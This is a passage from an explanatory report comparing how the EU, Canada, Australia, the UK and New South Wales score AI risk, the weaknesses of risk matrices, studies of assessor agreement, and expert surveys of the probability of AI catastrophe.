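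The severity-first approach can itself miss harm that accumulates from small effects. Gasiola and colleagues note that each post on a social media platform might affect a user's mental health only slightly, while the accumulated harm is large. A regulator that judged severity one post at a time would drop the platform from review at the first step. It would keep the platform under review if its measure of severity included the number of people affected and the total effect on each of them.

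The severity-first approach requires less precise measurement, which helps because fundamental rights have no natural unit. An EU court once ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad, but it is hard to see what price a court would put on freedom of expression. When the Commission assessed the likely effects of the AI Act, it concluded that it could not put a monetary value on the impact on fundamental rights.

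Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, partly by observing which rights courts put first when two conflict. A ranking is enough to decide which harms lie above a cut-off, but not to calculate expected harm. Someone who knows only that losing a home is worse than losing a month's income cannot work out whether a 10 per cent chance of the first is worse than a 30 per cent chance of the second.

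### How a company could lower its own risk

An assessor has just as much freedom in estimating probability, because the Act's definition does not specify whether to count one use or a year of use. Suppose one in 50,000 of the benefits system's decisions causes a claimant to lose their home. The probability for a single decision is 0.002 per cent. Over a year of 100,000 claims, the agency should expect two such cases, and the chance of at least one is about 86 per cent.

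Assessors also disagree about harm that nobody has observed yet. The supplier might test the system on 100 claims and find no serious errors. But if the true rate of serious errors were 3 per cent, a test of that size would still find none about 5 per cent of the time. A cautious assessor might therefore use 3 per cent, or 3,000 serious errors a year, while an optimistic one would use the observed rate of zero. If the supplier tested 1,000 claims and found no serious errors, the cautious figure would fall to about 0.3 per cent.

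Gasiola and colleagues warn that treating unobserved harm as impossible rewards a company for collecting less data. They call such behaviour *risk hacking*, meaning that a provider or deployer picks whichever interpretation puts its system in a lower category. Companies can do this because the Act lets them make the first assessment under both Article 6(3) and Article 9. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations, so that a company would have to report both the 0.002 per cent and the 86 per cent estimates.

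The warning is based on incentives rather than recorded cases. Most of these rules don't apply until December 2027, so companies have had little chance to exploit them. Government departments have a similar incentive, because a department that scores its own project has fewer duties if the score is low.

### Canada's points

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they use an automated system to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. In the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide to the questionnaire, 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points:

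| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, are about *mitigation*, meaning what the department does to manage those risks. They cover consultation, data quality, privacy, audit trails and ways for people to challenge a decision. The department deducts 15 per cent from its risk score only if it earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the project in one of four levels. Level I (little or no impact) runs up to 25 per cent, Level II (moderate) up to 50, Level III (high) up to 75 and Level IV (very high) up to 100.

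The level determines what the department has to do. Under the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, software at Levels I and II can make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. Level I needs no outside review, Levels II and III need at least one expert reviewer, and Level IV needs two. A department's most senior official must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system.

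Suppose the benefits system gets 95 risk points, which is 56 per cent of the maximum and puts it in Level III. If the agency earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80 per cent, it can reduce the system's score to about 81, or 48 per cent. That moves the system to Level II, where it can refuse claims on its own. With 61 mitigation points the agency would get no deduction, and with all 77 it would get the same deduction as with 62.

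Giving credit for safeguards is reasonable, but the deduction depends on whether safeguards such as audit trails and an appeals process exist, not on how many wrongful refusals they prevent. The deduction can also remove the strongest safeguard, the official who makes the final decision.

Because the tool adds up points, the consequences of a decision for people's health, rights and income cannot by themselves take a project beyond Level II. A system that got the maximum on every question about impact and nothing elsewhere would score 52 out of 169, or 31 per cent, which counts as moderate. Few real systems would have such a lopsided score, because a system with grave effects usually involves sensitive data and complicated software too.

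Reversibility is only one part of that impact area, although the government once gave it much more prominence. The 2024 version of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* guide distinguished the levels by reversibility and duration, from "reversible and brief" at the bottom to "irreversible and perpetual" at the top. Under the 2023 directive, effects at the levels in between were often likely to be reversible and short-term (Level II) or could be difficult to reverse and ongoing (Level III). In the May 2026 guide, the levels "also vary" with duration and reversibility, alongside the system's context and the risk associated with its data.

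The wording has changed more than the practice. The older questionnaire also added up points, and 42 of its 126 points were for impact, so the worst possible answers in that area came to 33 per cent, again Level II. The new wording describes the arithmetic more accurately, but the guide no longer states plainly that permanent effects belong in the top level, a statement that an official could have used to question a low score.

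The guide does not require departments to estimate the probability of harm. Several questions cover factors that make harm more likely, such as software that cannot explain its results or a system that people might exploit. The points for these questions are added to the same total as the points for severity, so the final score alone cannot distinguish a likely small harm from an unlikely large one.

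Departments must give their reasons for automating, including the expected benefits for clients and for the department. The guide's summary of the questions has no separate entry for what would happen without automation, though an official could describe a backlog among the reasons. These reasons cannot lower the score, because answers about risk can only add points and only mitigation can subtract them.

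Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design stage and again before launch, and they must publish the final result so that outsiders can challenge a score that understates the risk. The assessment need not take much work. A version with about 80 questions took at least 35 minutes, according to the Government of Canada's online form, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*.

### Australia's highest rating

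Australian Government officials rate an AI project on eight kinds of risk, including unfair discrimination, loss of privacy, reduced access to services and damage to the government's reputation. For each, they choose a likelihood and a consequence and look up the resulting rating in a risk matrix. The project's overall rating is the highest of the eight, not their sum.

Under this rule, unlike in Canada, low ratings for other risks cannot dilute a severe one. But a project with one medium risk gets the same overall rating as a project with eight. The rule also treats all eight kinds of risk as equally important. In the Australian Government's table of consequences, one sign of "severe" reputational damage is that a minister loses confidence in the agency. A system that causes this could therefore be rated as high as one that severely harms the public.

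Officials who are unsure between two ratings must choose the higher one, while Canadian departments that don't know an answer select the option with the lowest score.

Some of the descriptions of consequences mention reversibility, but always together with the scale of the harm. For access to services, the table rates limited, reversible problems as "minor" and widespread, irreversible ones as "severe". Neither description fits an irreversible harm to a few people. If the benefits system wrongly refused ten claimants and one of them died before the appeal, officials could cite the small number to choose "minor" or the death to choose "severe". The more general row, on harm to people, businesses and the environment, runs from "inconsequential glitches" to widespread and profound harm, with no mention of a single death. The government calls its examples illustrative, so officials could still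 choose "severe", but they would have to go beyond the table.

Officials rate the risks first and consider the expected benefits afterwards, when they decide whether to go ahead. This order gives a team that likes the project less excuse to understate its risks. However, the tool has no scale for benefits, so a decision-maker sees a formal rating for each risk but, at best, only a description of what people would lose without the system.

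### The UK's two scales

In its AI Risk Management Toolkit, published in September 2026, the UK Government comes closer to expected harm, because teams multiply their five-point scores for likelihood and impact. Unlike the Canadian guide, the toolkit links likelihood to probabilities:

| Score | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare | Below 5% |
| 2 | Unlikely | 5–20% |
| 3 | Possible | 20–50% |
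| 4 | Likely | 50–80% |
| 5 | Almost certain | Above 80% |

These bands give teams a shared meaning for words such as "unlikely", but they don't specify a time period or a number of uses. For a single decision, the fault that makes one claimant in 50,000 lose their home is rare and scores 1, but over a year its likelihood is 86 per cent, which counts as almost certain and scores 5. If the team gives it an impact of 4, the final score is therefore either 4 or 20. The lowest band is also very wide, so a 4 per cent chance of disaster and a one-in-a-million chance both score 1. A catastrophe in that band gets the same final score, 5, as a trivial harm that is almost certain.

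The toolkit uses figures to grade impact where it can. It rates a financial loss to the organisation as negligible below £10,000 and catastrophic above £1 million, and a delay in people's access to a service as negligible below an hour and catastrophic above 24 hours. The 24-hour threshold might suit an emergency phone line, but a benefits agency would have to rate an extra two days on a disability claim as catastrophic, even though such claims can take months.

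The toolkit rates costs to citizens below £1,000 as negligible, but it does not specify whether this limit applies to each person or to everyone together. If it applies to each person, a claimant's wrongful loss of £900 would be rated as negligible harm.

The impact table does not include death or injury. Physical and mental well-being is one of the toolkit's risk categories, but teams have to consult experts and assign a suitable score themselves. When a risk could have several outcomes, teams can weight each outcome or use the highest score. These methods can give very different results for a system whose usual errors are small but whose worst error is fatal.

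The toolkit has no scale for reversibility, but it asks teams whether people can contest a result and whether the organisation has a procedure for putting harm right. It also advises having a plan for when things go wrong, because a quick response could greatly reduce the impact. Teams can use their answers when they score impact, but the toolkit gives no rule for how much a good appeals process should lower the score.

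Another kind of reversibility is whether an organisation could go back to working without AI. One listed impact is that staff may lose skills, which makes this harder. In the earlier calculations, the benefits agency could always withdraw a faulty system and let officials decide claims again. If those officials have left or forgotten how to assess medical evidence, the agency can't end the harm just by finding the fault.

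The UK Government is more open than the others about the danger of excessive caution. It describes the fear of unknown risks as a barrier to adopting new technology, and lists "innovation stagnation" as a possible impact on an organisation, graded from minimal to a complete halt. The corresponding entries for citizens cover harms from using AI, such as delays, costs and lost trust, but not what people go without when a department decides against using it. Benefits are considered mainly through the department's risk appetite, which can allow larger risks when the expected gains outweigh them.

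### The four approaches compared

| | EU AI Act | Canada | Australia | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Part of the definition of risk; legislators settled much of it by listing uses | Part of the impact area, worth 52 of 169 points | Five consequence levels for each of eight kinds of risk | Five impact levels, some with sums of money or hours |
| Reversibility | A factor when the Commission adds to the list, but harm to health, safety or rights never counts as easily reversible | One topic within the impact area | Part of some consequence descriptions | No scale; questions about redress |
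| Likelihood | Part of the definition of risk, with no stated event or period | No separate scale | One side of the risk matrix | Five probability bands, with no stated period |
| Cost of not deploying | Benefit is a factor when the Commission adds to the list | Departments describe expected benefits, which cannot lower the score | Officials consider benefits after rating the risks | Benefits come in through risk appetite |

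The last row is the least developed. All four governments acknowledge that AI can do good, but none provides a scale for the harm that continues if a department keeps its existing process. The benefits agency's assessment would list the system's 3,000 wrongful refusals a year as a serious risk, but it would include the 4,000 that officials make only if somebody chose to mention them. Because nobody has to rate the existing process, the system could look worse even though it would reduce wrongful refusals by a quarter.

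The reason may be that these tools serve a narrower purpose. They determine how much scrutiny a system needs, and even a beneficial system may need a lot. An insulin pump controller, for example, deserves careful testing because so many people depend on it. A department that treats a high risk rating as a reason to reject a project is making a decision the rating can't support, because the rating covers the risks of deploying the system but not the harm of going without it.

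### Scoring benefits alongside harms

An earlier proposal covers benefits as well as harms. In November 2023, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy organisation, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory published the *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*, a template to help regulators choose which uses of AI deserve their attention. It pairs ten categories of harm with ten categories of benefit. Physical injury is paired with physical health, for example, and lost opportunities with access to opportunities. For the health pair, an assessor would consider both the patients whom an AI system misdiagnoses and those whose disease it finds earlier than a doctor would.

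Assessors can score both harms and benefits from 1 to 5. The severity of a harm depends on how acute it is, how widely it spreads, how long it lasts and whether it falls disproportionately on some groups. Benefits have four matching factors. Reversibility comes under duration, which includes how hard it is to appeal against a result or recover from it.

When judging likelihood, assessors consider probability and frequency for both harms and benefits. For harms, they also consider whether anyone would notice a fault in time to correct it and whether people can opt out. These extra questions make sense because a harm that nobody notices can go on for years.

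Regulators can then use the results to assess whether any category of harm exceeds a threshold, whether total harm exceeds total benefit, or whether one benefit is large enough to justify the use despite the harms. They can also scrutinize a system because its benefit is large, and might decide to fund it or make sure that everyone has fair access to it.

The scoring is weaker than this structure. SCSP and the Johns Hopkins laboratory warn that a 4 is not exactly twice as much as a 2, yet they also suggest averaging the scores and comparing totals. If the scores are only rankings, benefits that total 30 are not necessarily larger than harms that total 25. The template also lets each regulator choose the weights, so two regulators could score a system identically and reach opposite conclusions.

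Its most useful instruction is for assessors to record the baseline behind each score, which can be the harm done by the non-AI alternative. Without a baseline, the benefits agency might count the system's 3,000 wrongful refusals as a harm and the 1,000 it avoids as a benefit, and conclude that the system does three times as much harm as good. But officials would make 4,000 wrongful refusals without the system, so only the reduction of 1,000 belongs in the comparison, as a benefit. The agency would still have to count the 20 per cent chance of a hidden fault as a potential harm.

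## Tests of whether risk scores can be trusted

A risk score is useful only if larger risks get higher scores and different assessors score the same system similarly. Most of the evidence on ranking is mathematical, while the evidence on assessors comes mainly from experiments with small groups. Neither kind of evidence shows whether organisations that score their risks make better decisions. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) noted that little research had rigorously tested this, although risk matrices were already used in areas ranging from terrorism to highway construction.

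### How a matrix can misrank risks

The levels in a risk matrix are *ordinal*, which means they give an order but not the distances between levels. A risk with higher levels than another for both likelihood and severity has the larger expected harm, but if it is higher on one scale and lower on the other, readers cannot tell from the levels alone which risk is larger. For two risks placed at random in a five-by-five grid, one would be higher on both scales only 32 per cent of the time.

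Most matrices then merge the cells into a few ratings, which loses more information. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent.

Multiplying the levels, as the UK toolkit does, doesn't solve the problem. A risk with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3 scores 12, and one with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5 scores 10. If the five impact levels are relabeled as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, they stay in the same order, but the scores become 400 and 20,000. The ranking reverses even though nothing new has been learned about the risks. For financial losses, the steeper labels may be more accurate, since the toolkit's highest impact level starts at a loss 100 times as large as the upper limit of its lowest.

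Cox uses the term *range compression* for when a matrix gives identical ratings to very different risks. For example, two risks in the UK toolkit's lowest likelihood level can differ in probability by a factor of thousands. Severity scales can have the same fault. Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company, criticises an international aviation table that has no separate category for an accident with one or two deaths, so assessors would have to group it with the loss of an aircraft with mass casualties.

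In the UK toolkit, a 4 per cent chance of losing £2 million and a 90 per cent chance of losing £5,000 both score 5, although the expected losses are £80,000 and £4,500. The first has the lowest likelihood and the highest impact, and the second has the highest likelihood and the lowest impact. The Australian Government's matrix rates 11 of its 25 cells "medium", including those for a rare but severe harm and an almost certain but insignificant one.

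A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. If the smaller loss in the UK example rises to £12,000, it reaches the second impact level and scores 10, twice the score of the possible £2 million loss. Its expected cost is £10,800, still less than a seventh of the expected cost of the £2 million loss.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the one-ounce spills would count as negligible and the ten-pound spills as marginal or critical. The first leak would therefore get a medium risk rating and the second a high one, even though the first spills more than 52 pounds a week, five times as much as the second.

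### When a coin would do better

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random choice when probability and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that severe risks tend to be unlikely and likely risks tend to be mild. A simple matrix shows how this happens. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix splits each at 0.5. A risk is "low" if both values are below 0.5, "high" if both are above it, and "medium" otherwise. Suppose also that every risk an agency faces fits this equation:

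Probability = 0.75 − severity

A risk with a severity of 0.05 then has a probability of 0.70. It is rated medium because it is likely, but its expected harm is only 0.035. A risk with a severity of 0.35 has a probability of 0.40, so it is rated low, although its expected harm is 0.14, four times as large. All along the line, every low-rated risk has an expected harm above 0.125, and every medium-rated risk has one below it.

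Whenever the matrix rated two risks differently, the agency would deal with the wrong one first if it followed the matrix, whereas a coin toss would pick the right one half the time.

Real risks do not lie on a neat line, but many organisations show the same general pattern, with frequent small mistakes and few disasters. A matrix can rank two risks wrongly even when probability and severity are unrelated, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) points out in an explanation of Cox's proof.

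Better design can prevent some errors in risk matrices, such as inconsistent colouring. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers, most of the papers in one review coloured their matrices so that some red cells, which mean "unacceptable", were less risky than some yellow ones. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) sets out a way for public warning services to produce coherent warnings from a matrix and evaluate them consistently, but it starts from probabilistic forecasts of the hazard. Someone assessing a new AI system seldom has such forecasts, and if they did, they could calculate expected harm without the matrix.

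### Scores at the edge of a level

The benefits system's 20 per cent chance of a hidden fault is on the boundary between the UK toolkit's second and third likelihood levels. With an impact of 4, the fault scores 8 or 12, depending on which level the assessor chooses.

Such steps can also distort spending, and Cox warns that organisations cannot allocate resources effectively using a matrix's categories. Suppose tests at one agency would cut the chance of the fault from 19 to 6 per cent, while a cheaper check at another would cut it from 21 to 19 per cent. Since the fault would cause 10,000 extra wrongful refusals, the tests would prevent an expected 1,300 and the check 200. But the tests would leave the first agency's score at 8, while the check would lower the second's from 12 to 8. A minister who judged the agencies by their scores would therefore favour the second, even though its check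 would prevent fewer wrongful refusals.

### Whether assessors agree

People may read the same scale differently. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) reports that Budescu, Broomell and Por found large differences in how people understood verbal descriptions, even when given specific guidelines on what the terms meant. Probability bands like the UK toolkit's should help, but an official who thinks of "unlikely" as one chance in 100 may still choose level 2 without checking that it starts at 5 per cent.

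Experience does not guarantee agreement either. *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* describes two studies at a large European airline. In one, researchers used software to weigh the judgement of 14 experienced pilots and concluded that only four were reliable enough to use as experts. In the other, ten accident investigators assessed 12 real events from their own field, judging the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk. Their agreement was low to moderate.

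Giving assessors more time may not bring their risk ratings much closer together. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Assessors could give the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings remained widely scattered after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attribute this partly to differences in worldview and belief that assessors rarely state.

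Some of the most detailed evidence about AI comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. They used eight five-point scales, including one for the severity of potential harm and one for its likelihood. Each scale had written descriptions of its levels, and the psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes first.

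The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or from error. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers commonly call values below 0.40 poor. The results were 0.16 for likelihood and 0.19 for severity. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the estimates only to 0.37 and 0.41.

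These figures make the disagreement look larger than it was in points. If most responses deserve similar scores, there is little real variation to detect, so the correlation can be low even when the raters' scores are close. One psychiatrist's scores averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, which left little room to distinguish between responses. Across all eight scales, the average deviation was only about half a point. The psychiatrists agreed less on responses that might support suicidal thoughts, where a mistake could be fatal (an average deviation of 0.60), than on those that might punish behaviour linked to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (0.46).

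In interviews, the psychiatrists described different ideas of good care. One put safety first, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. Adding more psychiatrists would give a more stable average, but it wouldn't make them agree.

The psychiatrists' scores for severity and likelihood also had a correlation of 0.91. Jafari and colleagues think the psychiatrists relied on one overall impression of risk, although the most harmful responses may really have been the ones that people were most likely to act on. If they did rely on one impression, multiplying the scores would only square it, though the matrix would appear to combine two pieces of information. For example, two risks that an assessor rated 2 and 4 overall would score 4 and 16.

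How much experts agree on an AI system's legal category seems to depend on the system. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) tested software that classifies AI systems under the Act and asked five AI ethics experts to classify them too. All five classified a tool that ranks job applicants as high-risk. For a tool that outlines structures in medical scans and predicts body statistics, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. The researchers had picked the medical tool because the fact that decides its category is open to dispute, so such a split may be unusual. The experts gave their answers while checking the software's, which may have made their own more similar.

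Many of the people who classify systems at work have less expertise. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, observed 11 employees of a large company as they used an online questionnaire to classify their AI systems under the Act, then had another 67 use it alone. Of the 67, 21 had difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned the one about whether other EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. Several of the 11 answered the question about banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse their system instead of considering its intended use, which often led them to the wrong category. Because the employees classified their own systems, the study did not measure how often two people would disagree about the same one.

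People may find it easier to agree on the order of risks than on their exact levels. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), researchers from different disciplines ranked four AI scenarios in broadly the same order, both by risk and by imminence. But governance researchers thought the scenarios were more imminent than technical researchers did. A group like this could agree on which risk to examine first and still disagree about whether it exceeds a limit.

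### Breaking the judgement into parts

A possible remedy is to replace one large judgement with several smaller ones. At the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg divided descriptions of information security threats into smaller parts before people rated them. Overall, the ratings depended on the rater as much as before, but there were strong signs of improvement among the raters with the most expertise.

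Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, propose replacing direct estimates of likelihood and impact with 64 factors that assessors can observe. To judge the likelihood of biased decisions, for example, an assessor would check whether anyone had tested the system for bias, whether the application was new and how often similar incidents had happened. One factor for impact is how difficult the harm would be to put right.

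Two people should agree more easily on whether a test took place than on the chance of a biased decision. But somebody still has to decide how much a missing test counts. Murphy and Matthews also add up the points, so their method could have the same weakness as Canada's questionnaire, where low scores on other questions can keep the total low despite a grave harm.

### The New South Wales redesign

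The Australian state of New South Wales (NSW) has gone further and stopped asking officials to weigh likelihood against impact. Techpartner.news' *NSW govt redesigns AI framework for agencies* reports that the state introduced a new AI Assessment Framework in January 2026. Under the old framework, agencies judged their own level of risk. The process could take more than 40 hours and required a lot of specialist help even for low-risk uses, according to Digital NSW, the state's digital service. *Building Trust in Government AI*, from the national science agency CSIRO, also reports that existing frameworks sometimes gave inconsistent results for similar uses. NSW officials designed the new framework, and CSIRO's Data61 unit helped refine and test it.

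Officials now answer 16 questions in about 15 minutes, and built-in rules produce the rating. The questions cover matters such as how independently the system acts, what data it uses and what decisions it influences. For higher-risk uses, a second stage identifies specific risks and the controls the agency needs.

The framework separates two sources of risk. One is *intrinsic risk*, which comes from the task and exists whether AI, ordinary software or a person does it. It depends on the task's purpose, whether the harm could be irreversible, and who would be affected and how vulnerable they are. A use is high-risk by default if it inherently involves health, safety or fundamental rights, or could do irreversible harm.

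*Design risk* comes from how the agency builds and runs the system. It has seven dimensions: autonomy and human override, data sensitivity, redress, the system's maturity, transparency and control, security, and how directly the system makes decisions. A better design can reduce design risk but not intrinsic risk.

Reversibility therefore affects both intrinsic risk and design risk. If the benefits system wrongly refuses a claimant, they might lose a tenancy that nobody can restore, which is an intrinsic risk. A quick appeals process that restores the money lowers the design risk. Keeping the two risks separate makes it harder for an agency to argue that a good appeals process makes every harm reversible.

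CSIRO suggests that this separation lets experts in a field concentrate on whether to pursue an AI use at all. But if a risk exists whether officials or software do the task, it is not a reason to prefer officials. Deciding disability claims, for example, would have a high intrinsic risk even if officials did it without computers.

The rules work in four layers:

- The intrinsic-risk layer identifies uses that are high-risk by default. It would include the benefits system.
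- The pattern-matching layer detects dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data and no means of redress.
- The safety-net layer catches high risks that the other rules may have missed and identifies new patterns of risky design.
- The score-based layer adds up points and compares the result with those of the earlier layers. A mismatch can reveal an unusual case that the rules handle badly.

Under this approach, the benefits system is high-risk whether the chance of a hidden fault is 2 per cent or 40 per cent. This avoids the problem of a fault whose likelihood falls between two levels, but it also means the rating cannot help the agency decide whether the chance is above or below its break-even probability.

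The framework does not eliminate range compression either. According to the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, a public chatbot that helps people apply for services would also be high-risk, because it could collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive. Both systems would need extra safeguards and a referral to the state's AI Review Committee. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* describes the committee's advice as non-binding, so the agency would make the final decision.

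### What the New South Wales validation tested

CSIRO reports that the developers tested the rules on more than 2,400 AI use cases. Of these, 20 were reference cases with a known risk level of high, medium or low, taken from real NSW projects, examples in the EU AI Act and documented AI incidents. CSIRO says the rules consistently identified high-risk cases and matched the expected results, but it gives no error rate.

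The reference cases make up less than 1 per cent of the total. Even if the rules classified all 20 correctly, that would be weak evidence of a low error rate, because rules that were wrong 14 per cent of the time would get all 20 randomly chosen cases right about one time in 20. The reference cases were also not a random sample, and well-known examples are probably easier to classify than an ordinary project with an unclear purpose. CSIRO names the EU AI Act and incident databases among the sources behind the framework, so the rules may do better on cases from those sources than on others.

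A more basic limitation is that the expected classifications are judgements. Matching them shows that the rules reproduce what experts or legislators already thought, but not that high-rated systems go on to do more harm than low-rated ones. If those experts or legislators underestimate the risk of a certain kind of system, the rules can repeat the mistake and still pass the test.

To find out, NSW would have to record each rating and follow the systems for several years. Even then, the results would be hard to interpret because high-rated systems get extra safeguards. If the safeguards worked, those systems might do no more harm than the low-rated ones, and the ratings would look useless. Harm among low-rated systems would be more informative, since they get less scrutiny.

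The built-in rules should improve agreement between assessors, because two officials who give the same answers will get the same rating. But officials may answer differently if, for example, one considers a lost tenancy irreversible and another thinks that rehousing the claimant reverses it. CSIRO reports testing how easy the framework was for agency staff to use, but it doesn't report how often different staff gave the same answers.

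### Matrices for triage and discussion

Cox recommends using risk matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements built into them. They may still be good enough for some purposes, such as deciding what to study first. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a screening tool that can help decide which issues need treatment first and which need no further consideration for now.

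If a team has listed 60 risks and has time to study ten, a rough order is much better than none. Swapping the eighth and ninth risks matters little, because the team will study both. Ranking a serious risk too low to be studied is a bigger problem. For example, a team that studied only risks scoring 10 or more in the UK toolkit would ignore a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe. The team can avoid this by also studying every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems.

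A matrix can also help people discover why they disagree, provided they score the risks separately before they talk. Two officials at the benefits agency might score the same risk 4 and 20 only because one is considering a single decision and the other a whole year. Averaging their scores to 12 would hide this difference. If each also writes down the event, the period and a probability, they can find the misunderstanding in a few minutes.

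Some disagreements will remain because people have different values, as with the psychiatrists. Whoever decides whether to use the system should then see each score and the reasons for it, since an average may not represent anyone's view.

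## Expert estimates and models of how likely harm is

The benefits agency's calculations began with a 20 per cent chance of a hidden fault, but a real agency would need a basis for that figure. New AI systems have few past failures to count, and incidents involving earlier systems may reveal little about new ones. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a general shortage of data on harm directly attributable to AI. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk.

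Assessors rely heavily on judgement to estimate how likely a harm is. They can ask experts for a probability outright, or split the harm into steps and ask about each one. Experiments can then replace some of the guesses with measurements.

### A panel of 272 experts

In a *Delphi study*, experts give estimates, see the panel's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the reasons can show that two people understood a question differently. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three.

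The study covered 24 kinds of risk. Experts rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to show how likely the risk was to cause each level over the next five years. "Substantial" included 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or an intangible harm on the same scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

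The table gives the panel's average estimates of the chance of catastrophe by late 2030, for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
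| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual, where organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In the other scenario, where organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent.

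The difference between the two scenarios reflects the experts' beliefs about policy rather than the measured effect of any policy. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations briefly, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards while another imagined strict licensing.

The intervals show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts. Individual opinions varied much more, particularly about catastrophe, and the true chance could lie well outside the interval if the experts share a mistake.

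A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events they give a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time. Saeri and colleagues do not claim that their panel is calibrated. Its members specialise in AI risk but may not have a record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their colleagues. The panel's estimates were within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, but this is a loose match, since estimates of 2 per cent and 20 per cent are also within a factor of ten and could lead to opposite decisions.

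The definition of catastrophe also covers very different events. A loss of $100 billion within five years is much easier to imagine than a million deaths, so an expert thinking mainly about money could give a higher estimate than one thinking about lives. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

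The probabilities of the individual risks cannot simply be added to get an overall probability of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but 10 per cent if they all depended on the same underlying event. The study's questions did not cover the combined chance, and Saeri and colleagues think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

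### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Comparing AI specialists with *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions in other fields, can help show whether the specialists are unusually pessimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public from May and June 2026. It asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public.

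In earlier research on long-range forecasts, experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. On this question the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic, so specialist bias cannot explain the experts' answer. But the agreement between the two groups is only weak evidence that they are right, because neither has had the chance to build a track record on events decades away.

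The experts also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 16 per cent chance by then. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone higher, at 21.5 per cent, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. Part of the gap may be because the Delphi panel could count intangible harms and damage that builds up over five years, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a single event. Saeri and colleagues also reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the Institute reported medians.

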